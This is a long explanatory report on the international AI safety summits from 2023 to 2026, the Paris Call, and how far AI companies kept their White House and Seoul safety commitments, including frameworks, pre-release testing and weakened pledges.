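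The new Congress will have a different Speaker, probably Jeffries, and Schumer will lead a Senate majority again. Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, so a bill would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), legislators still disagree about which ideas belong in a final bill, whether it should override state law and whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. Lau and colleagues report that, to protect their own territory, some incoming House committee leaders have already lobbied against a special panel. Even if Congress agreed quickly, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin until 18 months after it became law.

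## What the international summits produced

The international summits produced declarations by states, promises by companies, new institutions and announcements of investment. Unlike the Senate forums, they were not tied to a legislature.

| Summit | States | Companies | New institutions | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration | Some agree that governments should help test new models | British and American AI safety institutes; an international scientific report | Not a main theme |
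| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU sign a declaration | 16 make safety promises | A plan to link the institutes | Not a main theme |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations sign; the US and Britain refuse | The Seoul promises fall due | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI | €109 billion for France, €200 billion for the EU |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries and two organisations, on the fullest published list | 13 make two promises | Voluntary platforms and networks | Over $200 billion for India |

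The institutions have lasted best, although most have been renamed. Each host more or less started again with a new subject, so the declarations have lasted worst.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the safety institutes

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, but they accepted no duties. Its achievement was that the United States and China signed the same description of the danger. Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative on AI, called it "remarkable" to have done so much in the ten weeks since Britain announced the summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* also quotes Julian David of the trade body techUK, who praised Britain for getting both powers into the room but warned that a "showpiece every six months" would not be enough.

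Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and develops better tests. The summit was only partly responsible. Sunak announced the British institute a week before the summit, and it grew out of an existing £100 million taskforce. The American government announced its institute at the summit, but Biden signed a broad executive order on AI the same week, so the government might have set one up anyway. By January 2025, nine countries, including Kenya and Singapore, and the EU's AI Office had joined an international network of such institutes, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

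The British and American institutes and the network have all since dropped "safety" from their names. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and serious crime, not bias or free speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to look at national security risks and help American companies compete. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

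The institutes narrowed their work but kept testing models. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those its predecessor had made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The administration disliked AI regulation and could easily have closed the institute, so the new agreements are good evidence that officials found it useful.

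CAISI's influence is less secure. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave CAISI's parent agency only an advisory role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the scheme would connect to CAISI's testing.

The scientific report has also lasted. After Bletchley, the British government commissioned a summary of what researchers knew about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. According to Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024), the new institute hosted the writing group, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired it. The group was not to make policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for governments that disagreed about regulation to support the report. About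 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations backed the project. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full report before Paris and the second before New Delhi.

The United Nations has since set up a similar panel with a wider scope, made up of 40 scientists and other experts and co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. When the panel presented its first report in July 2026, the co-chairs also declined to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicise the evidence. Later that month, participants at a closed discussion organised by Tanner and colleagues' group thought that the two reports had helped different international forums converge on the same risks. A shared list of risks is useful, but governments don't have to act on it.

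Seoul did less than Bletchley to build institutions, but it set a deadline for companies. The 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, setting out the risks they test for and what they will do if those risks become too high. A civil society tracker later judged that six had fully met their promises, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Governments and companies also agreed to use the Paris summit to define "red lines" for AI, meaning levels of risk that would require international action, TVC News reported.

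### Paris and the missing signatures

France did not use the summit to define them. CSIS saw the summit's new title as a shift towards AI adoption. Safety had been the whole subject of the first summit, but in the governments' main text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), it was one of seven qualities listed. According to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*, the signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

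The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) gives the same total of 60 countries and organisations. China and India were among the signatories.

The United States and Britain refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that regulation could hold back AI and that governments needed rules that would help the technology develop, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Britain complained that the text contained too little. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder national security questions. RUSI's *We Need to Avert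 an AI Safety Winter* suggested that Britain's position could be read as a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley.

That reading is plausible, since Britain continued to fund its institute. But a government that only wanted to avoid a quarrel with a new American president would also have had reason to refuse, and would probably not have said so. Either way, the refusals left the countries that had set up the first two safety institutes outside the main agreement, and one of them, the United States, was home to most of the leading AI companies.

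Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", but it offered more to investors. Besides Macron's €109 billion, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced that the EU aimed to generate €200 billion of investment in AI. These figures describe intentions, largely those of other people, because the politicians who announce them do not control most of the money.

### New Delhi and the word "voluntary"

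The United States did sign in New Delhi, where the declaration was worded loosely enough for it to accept. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". Six times, the governments only "take note" of something, such as a set of principles for retraining workers or a platform for sharing successful uses of AI. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel.

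Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the same summit that the United States rejected centralised oversight of AI, Nolan reported, and signing the text did not require him to change that position. The governments endorsed it only weeks after the second edition of the scientific report had described many risks, so better evidence was evidently not what they lacked.

The India summit may still have reflected what most governments wanted. Before the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. In these, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Countries with few data centres and AI engineers understandably want access to the technology, and a declaration about catastrophic risk does little for them.

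Reports of how many endorsed the declaration vary between 88 and 92, mainly because the list grew. Nolan's figure of 88, from just after the summit, combines 86 countries with two international organisations. The list published with the declaration on an Indian embassy's website has 89 entries: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Anantam IAS's *AI Impact Summit 2026 New Delhi*, a guide for people taking India's civil service exams, gives 91 partners, including 89 countries, which would fit two more countries joining. A total of 92 would fit one more after that. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, probably because it counts the organisations on the embassy's list as countries and then adds the EU again. The embassy's figure of 87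 countries and two organisations is the safest because its list names each of them.

The wider projects attracted fewer supporters. Only 22 countries signed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which concerns access to basic AI resources, according to *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026) in the Indian weekly Organiser. The article argues that such non-binding frameworks are necessary first steps towards binding agreements. The summits' record gives little support to that view, since governments had dropped Bletchley's subject by their fourth meeting instead of going further on it. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* raised the concern that governments were adding new charters and platforms without having followed through on the old ones.

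### What the companies promised in New Delhi

Thirteen companies, both global developers and Indian firms, adopted the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The governments' declaration does not include either commitment.

The first is about evidence of how people use AI. Companies would analyse their own usage data and publish anonymous, combined results so that governments could see how AI was affecting jobs, skills and productivity. A labour ministry can survey employers about chatbots, but only the developer can see what millions of people ask its chatbot to do. But the companies would also decide what to publish, and they would prefer a summary showing many people learning to code to one showing employers replacing programmers.

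Under the second commitment, companies would improve testing in languages and cultures that existing tests mostly leave out. They would work with governments and other organisations to develop test questions, data and expertise. Global Government Forum reported that the commitment allowed "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods, which makes the commitment easier to join but companies' results harder to compare.

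Neither promise addresses the dangers that governments discussed in 2023. The testing discussed at Bletchley was meant to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, or might escape human control. The testing promised at New Delhi is mainly meant to find out whether a model works well for speakers of languages such as Marathi. The two overlap somewhat, because a model's safeguards may also work less well in languages its developer rarely tests, but a company could keep the New Delhi promise without checking those safeguards.

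The first promise comes closer to what unions and rights groups had asked for in their 2023 open letter. They would probably not have chosen a voluntary summary written by the companies, but the subject had at least reached the agenda.

Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, said that people in the corridors had discussed dangers ranging from child safety to loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. The two remarks are compatible, because Russell was judging the commitments by whether the process was continuing and Brakel by what was in them.

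The summit's largest figures by far were for investment. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years. The two biggest pledges that Nolan lists, $110 billion from Reliance Industries over seven years and $100 billion from Adani Group by 2035, run for much longer. If both companies spent evenly, they would provide a little over $50 billion in the first two years, so most of the $200 billion would have to come from others. Microsoft's plans included $17.5 billion that it had committed to India the year before. This investment may well outlast any declaration, because companies rarely abandon half-built data centres, but it is hard to say how much of it depended on the summit.

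### Proposals for a more permanent series

Velasco and colleagues make the strongest case for the summits in their Oxford Martin memo of January 2025. They credit the series with prompting governments and companies to act, and count the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul promises, the scientific report and the safety institutes among its early achievements. They also think it helped strengthen AI companies' internal safety teams, and that regular meetings kept up the pressure. Their best example is the Seoul deadline, because companies knew when the next meeting would be and that people there would ask about the frameworks.

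Most of these products certainly exist, but it is harder to show that the summits caused them. The memo, which is presented as a practical guide and not an academic paper, does not compare the results with what would have happened without the summits. It also gives no named example of a safety team that gained influence.

Several of the 30 authors were judging work they had taken part in. Henry de Zoete led the British government's preparations for Bletchley, helped set up its safety institute and was one of Britain's chief negotiators for Seoul. Bengio chaired the scientific report. Two others, Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart, worked for Google DeepMind, whose parent company had made promises at Seoul. These ties are a reason to treat the memo's praise as testimony from participants, though they don't make the memo wrong, and de Zoete in particular would know things about the negotiations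 that an outside critic could not. The memo also says that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

The memo's main proposal is to split the series into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of the most advanced AI. It would include the countries with the most relevant talent, companies or rules, and the leading AI companies would take part, perhaps as observers. Its members would set their own agenda and choose hosts from among themselves two years ahead. The memo's list of possible members has 15 countries and the EU. It includes China, India and the United Arab Emirates but leaves out every country in Africa and Latin America, including Kenya, which belonged to the network of safety institutes. Track 2 would be open to more countries and would discuss how AI could serve the public.

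A small group can agree more easily, and the United Nations already gives every country a seat. But the division would make official what Hickok and colleagues object to, by putting companies in the room where governments take decisions and most campaigners and poorer countries in the other. One could answer that hosts already leave people out without having to explain why, and that published criteria would at least give those people something to argue against. That answer would be stronger if Track 1 reserved some places for critics, as the organisers of the Senate forums did.

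The memo also proposes a secretariat to prepare meetings and keep records, so that less knowledge is lost when one host hands over to the next. It considers a fully independent permanent body but favors a small core team that would serve through several summits alongside staff appointed by the host. It warns that too much structure could put off governments, which pay for a summit partly because they can shape it. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, and smaller meetings between the annual summits would check progress on earlier promises.

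In 2025 they thought the flexible model had "worked well so far", but warned that later hosts might know less about advanced AI safety than Britain did. The July 2026 update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), is more critical. It argues that informal structures, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat are limiting the series' long-term effect on policy. It again argues for two tracks and calls for a more durable secretariat. Bengio and Barnhart are again co-authors.

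The fate of the red lines partly supports them. A permanent team could have reminded France that governments had left the question to the Paris summit, and a multi-year agenda might have kept it on the programme, but no secretariat could have made the Trump administration agree to the answer. Governments have since addressed a problem raised in the first memo by naming hosts further ahead. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host in 2028, the year after Geneva. Checking past commitments has meanwhile fallen to outsiders such as the nonprofit Partnership on AI, which promised in *Building Momentum* to track those from all four summits.

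The summits also face more competition than before. In June 2026 France brought AI executives to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, the group of large rich democracies. In July all 193 members of the United Nations had seats at its first dialogue on AI governance, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Velasco and colleagues had argued in 2025 that no other forum specialised in the most advanced AI. That was a good reason to keep the summits focused on advanced AI, but the New Delhi summit had moved away from it, and by the end of 2026 Macron was pursuing the subject elsewhere.

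### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video for a meeting outside the summit series. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which returned to the subjects of 2023. Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (Haber, 2026) reports that the Canadian government's list of signatories also includes four civil society organisations, among them Bengio's safety group LawZero.

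Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the signatories, probably by mistake, since Japan is not on the Canadian list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did take part, and stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also took part, but Britain did not sign. He planned to pursue international standards through the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

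The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did China. Google and Meta did not sign it either, although both had signed Trump's accord six weeks earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, only Canada, France and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call.

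Those who did sign agreed to more than any of the summit declarations contained. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format, in one public repository.
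- They will strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and consider a dedicated international mechanism for this.
- Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have ways to shut them down.
- Governments will provide confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

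Libnanews noted that the French presidency's communiqué had no timetable or penalties, and Stanciuc found no shared limits on risk. The terms therefore require a developer to be able to switch a model off, but don't specify when it must do so. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". BetaKit also doubted how effective the promises could be without the two countries leading the AI race.

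Some of the terms will be fairly easy to check, which is an advantage over New Delhi. Anyone will be able to see whether the public repository exists and which companies have put results in it. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by naming the earlier efforts it builds on. From the four summits, it mentions only the companies' promises at Seoul and none of the governments' declarations. The common evaluations will also draw on the network of former safety institutes, ABC Color reported.

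## Whether companies kept their promises

The Seoul promises are the easiest to check because the companies agreed to publish something by a fixed date. Outsiders have had more trouble checking the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and the understanding at Bletchley Park that governments could test new models before release. It is also harder to find out whether a company would have done the same thing without promising than to check whether it kept its promise.

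### Eight promises to the White House

Apple joined the first 15 signatories of the 2023 White House promises in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. In August 2025, a team of researchers, including two from Stanford University, published the first comprehensive check of whether the companies had kept these promises. The team turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards people for reporting flaws in its AI. They scored all 16 companies on information that was public by the end of 2024, using each company's most prominent model for indicators that concerned a particular model.

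The average score was 53 per cent, or about 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple did worst with 13 per cent, though it had had only about five months since signing. Scores also varied widely from one promise to another:

| What companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them on purpose, with outside experts taking part | 3 | 35% |
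| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights, the files that hold a trained model | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society and work to reduce them | 4 | 55% |
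| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | 3 | 35% |

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Salesforce had run 19 exercises in which its own staff attacked its systems to find weaknesses, but it got no point for internal testing because nothing public showed that the exercises covered misuse, harm to society and national security, as the promise required. They may well have covered all three. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish what they did, so a company could have kept most of the others without telling anyone.

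A November 2025 update from Bengio's group of scientists, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cited a study with the same pattern and described companies as showing "the lowest commitment to model weight security efforts". But the scores measure how much companies disclosed about their security, not how committed they were to it, and a company with excellent security might disclose very little. The researchers acknowledged that fully disclosing how a company protects its weights could make them easier to steal.

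For that lowest score, the researchers asked whether each company described how it secured its weights, whether it had a programme to detect threats from insiders, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. Across these three indicators, the 16 companies earned eight of 48 possible points, an average of 17 per cent. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got two each, Amazon and Google got one each, and the other eleven got none.

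The detailed tables in the same study give a lower figure of 23 per cent, or 11 points. The higher figure includes three more points for Palantir, which got full marks there automatically because the researchers did not think it developed frontier models. The lower figure is the better guide, since those points don't reflect anything Palantir did.

Automatic points also raised some companies' totals. Anthropic made no audio or image models, so it got all four points for labelling such content. Excluding that promise, it scored 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent. Half of Palantir's 14 points in the detailed tables were automatic, and it earned seven of the other 23 available points.

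A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise. The White House had never specified what would be enough, so the researchers credited any constructive step. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium that the American safety institute had set up. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

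That vagueness made scoring difficult even for people who had written the indicators. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about three-quarters. They blamed much of the disagreement on the wording. The team also rejected some of the companies' claims. Meta, for example, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models, but the researchers thought that sharing had to go beyond what the public could already read.

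The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work on advanced models, averaged 74 per cent, and the other companies averaged 41 per cent. Membership could earn a company at most two points, or about seven percentage points, which explains only a little of the gap. A better explanation is that several of the later signatories, such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, were not among the leading model developers. The promises suited them poorly, and the researchers recommended different promises for companies with different roles.

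Some of the scores are probably out of date. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that 11 of 12 companies with published safety frameworks covered the protection of model weights in them. The 11 included Meta, Cohere and Nvidia, which had each scored zero on that promise a year earlier. These three had at least begun to describe what they would do, but their frameworks don't show whether they maintain the safeguards.

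### Who published a framework after Seoul

Under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it committed in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company's safety framework, due before the Paris summit, was meant to show how it was doing this.

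Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the 16 original signatories, had already released detailed frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The others had almost nine months, until 10 February 2025, to release theirs. By 7 February, Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax had also signed, bringing the total to 20, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

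About ten of the original 16 companies had published something by the deadline. An early version of METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes ten of them, although xAI had published only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group behind the tracker cited by ITU, found six companies fully compliant, four partially compliant and six below that. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. Meta was on METR's list, but The Midas Project counted it among the ten companies that had not done everything they promised, because the group graded what the frameworks contained as well as whether they existed.

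Few other companies have published frameworks since then. METR (2025) counted 12 in March 2025, after Nvidia published its framework, and still counted 12 that December.

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had published something related | IBM (a summary of its AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
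| Had published neither | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

All six original signatories that missed the deadline therefore still had not published a framework ten months later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. Some companies from France, the United States, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had not either. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral still had no published framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

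Some of them may think the promise no longer applies. It covers only frontier models, which the text defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Inflection or IBM could reasonably argue that it has none. That would be a good reason to publish a short statement saying so, but not to stay silent, since the companies knew what they were making when they signed.

Mistral has less of an excuse, because it still competes to build leading models. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires signatories to give regulators a safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Mistral may therefore have written a framework that only officials can read, although it promised in Seoul to publish one.

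### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that committed it to very little, so several groups have also examined the frameworks' contents. METR's comparison of December 2025 is the simplest, because it records only whether each framework includes certain elements. Nine of the 12 frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine include conditions for halting the release of a model, and eight include conditions for halting its development. The companies had promised all three in Seoul. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all three, and Cohere's contains none.

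Even the lower count of six of the 20 signatories is generous, because METR did not grade how strict the conditions were. In a study for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, Stelling and colleagues came closer to doing this by scoring the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

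These low scores partly reflect the standard Stelling and colleagues chose. They accept that a young industry might naturally score badly against nuclear operators, which have had decades to learn from accidents. But they also calculated that a company copying the best practices already in use among the 12 would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where companies can borrow arrangements that banks and airlines already use. Yet seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

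Vague language caused some of the other low marks. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, without naming who would decide. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they tended to use words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. This fails the companies' own standard, since according to a note at the end of the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

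The newest grading covers nine companies, seven of which signed in Seoul, and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute collected the evidence and asked seven outside experts to grade the companies from A to F. The table shows the experts' grades for safety frameworks beside METR's findings from six months earlier.

| Signatory | Thresholds | Halting release | Halting development | Expert grade, 2026 |
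|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | D |
| Z.ai | No framework | No framework | No framework | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | No framework | No framework | F |

xAI's framework was worth only one step on the scale more than having none, as Z.ai's grade shows. The experts faulted xAI for naming nobody with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Z.ai got some credit for having a dedicated safety team. The Chinese company Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul promises, also got a D-.

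The institute also recorded how far companies had put their frameworks into practice. It listed Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially in operation, relying on Anthropic's own account for its rating. Those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still in progress two years after Seoul. But a less demanding framework is easier to finish, and Meta's got a lower grade than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's.

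The graders are not neutral about AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and that several of its experts, including Stuart Russell, share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair objection to some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral could not publish a framework describing its approach.

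The two gradings also don't independently confirm each other. The Future of Life Institute's own experts did its scoring, but they used SaferAI's criteria for this part of the index and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Both gradings put Anthropic first, as The Midas Project had, and a grader with different priorities might have ranked the companies differently. Anyone can check, though, which companies' frameworks are missing.

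### Promises that became weaker

Companies can also publish a framework and later weaken it. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by the middle of the year. Versions before 3.0 committed Anthropic to pausing on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. The experts found that version 3.0 promised only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. One of them thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

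The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from their commitments. It said that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently, and that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. These three companies and Anthropic are among the six whose frameworks had all the elements that METR looked for in December 2025, so they had more to withdraw than companies with less complete frameworks.

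There is a serious argument for making a pause conditional, because a careful company that stops alone may lose customers and influence to a careless one without preventing the danger. But suppose four companies each promise to pause if the other three do, and all four then build models they can't make safe. None has to pause first, so all four can carry on without breaking their promises. Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could weaken their standards together.

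Whether this breaks the Seoul promise depends on how one reads one clause. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high, and they made no exception for what competitors do. But they stated at the start of the text that their approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future", provided that they explained the changes and their reasons in public. On a strict reading, a company may change how it keeps risks below a threshold but may not abandon the threshold when a rival does. A company's lawyer would probably argue that the clause covers the paragraph on pausing as well.

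The duty to give reasons is clearer. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification or a list of changes. Such a list would help outsiders tell a sensible revision from a retreat. A company that weakened its framework without a clear justification broke the clause's one condition for changing course, which a page of explanation could have met.

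### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken Seoul promise concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025 without a full account of its safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. They objected to the delay and to the company's failure to make clear at the time which outside bodies, including governments, had tested the model. Google told TIME that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

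Both sides could find support in the text. The companies had promised to be publicly transparent about how they were carrying out their commitments, and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing their models' risks. Releasing a model weeks before explaining its tests seems contrary to the purpose of that promise, because the public is already using the model by then. But the text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model. It also asks companies to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company could answer that they are not.

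The parliamentarians therefore had good reason to criticize Google's conduct, but a weaker case that it had broken the letter of its promise. The companies had not agreed in Seoul to publish their test results on the day of release, a commitment that would have prevented the dispute.

### Testing before release

The understanding at Bletchley was even vaguer. Several AI companies agreed to open their models to the British safety institute, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The participants set no start date and did not settle which models were covered, how long the testers would have or how much of a model they would see.

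In April 2024, almost six months later, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute access to models before release. This did not clearly break their promise, because they had never agreed when to start. A company could reasonably want to know who would handle its unreleased models, and how securely, before sending them to an institute only a few months old. It could also use such questions to delay testing indefinitely.

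Testing did begin in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They published both sets of results that year. Of the 16 companies scored on their White House promises as of the end of 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI got a point for sharing information with government, because both had agreements giving the American institute direct access to their models. With the agreements of May 2026, the American institute's successor, CAISI, had arrangements with five developers.

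By that measure the Bletchley understanding has held up better than the delays of 2024 suggested, and it has outlasted changes of government in both countries. But testing before release doesn't prevent harm from a company's own earlier use of a model, a risk few people were discussing in 2023. Companies now use their newest models internally before they sell them, and a model that can find security flaws or do AI research can cause trouble there too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company of the nine to disclose how outside tests related to internal use, so the others may have done the same or worse. A company that uses a model internally before outside testing is finished has still kept to the Bletchley wording, because it has not released the model.

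Outside testing also differs from an outside audit, in which somebody checks the company's own safety work. The experts found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay some of their outside testers, which could make the testers less willing to publish unfavorable findings. Government institutes don't depend on company fees, which is a reason to value the work that began at Bletchley, though officials still need a company's permission to test.

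A government that has a model's test results must still decide what to do with them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, within days of the model's public release. Whatever officials had learned about the model before its release, they had not decided whether the public should have it.

### Wording that outsiders can check

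The three sets of promises differ mainly in what somebody outside the company can observe.

| Promise | Who can check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Anyone | About 10 of 16 met the deadline |
| Make AI-generated audio and images recognisable | Mostly anyone who uses the product | Average of 84% for the eight companies with such models |
| Set thresholds and stop if risks stay above them | Anyone, if the thresholds are measurable | Few companies wrote measurable ones |
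| Protect model weights | People with access to the company's systems | Little public evidence either way |
| Protect children | Nobody can say what would be enough | Scorers credited any constructive step |
| Let governments test models before release | The governments | A slow start, then agreements with several developers |

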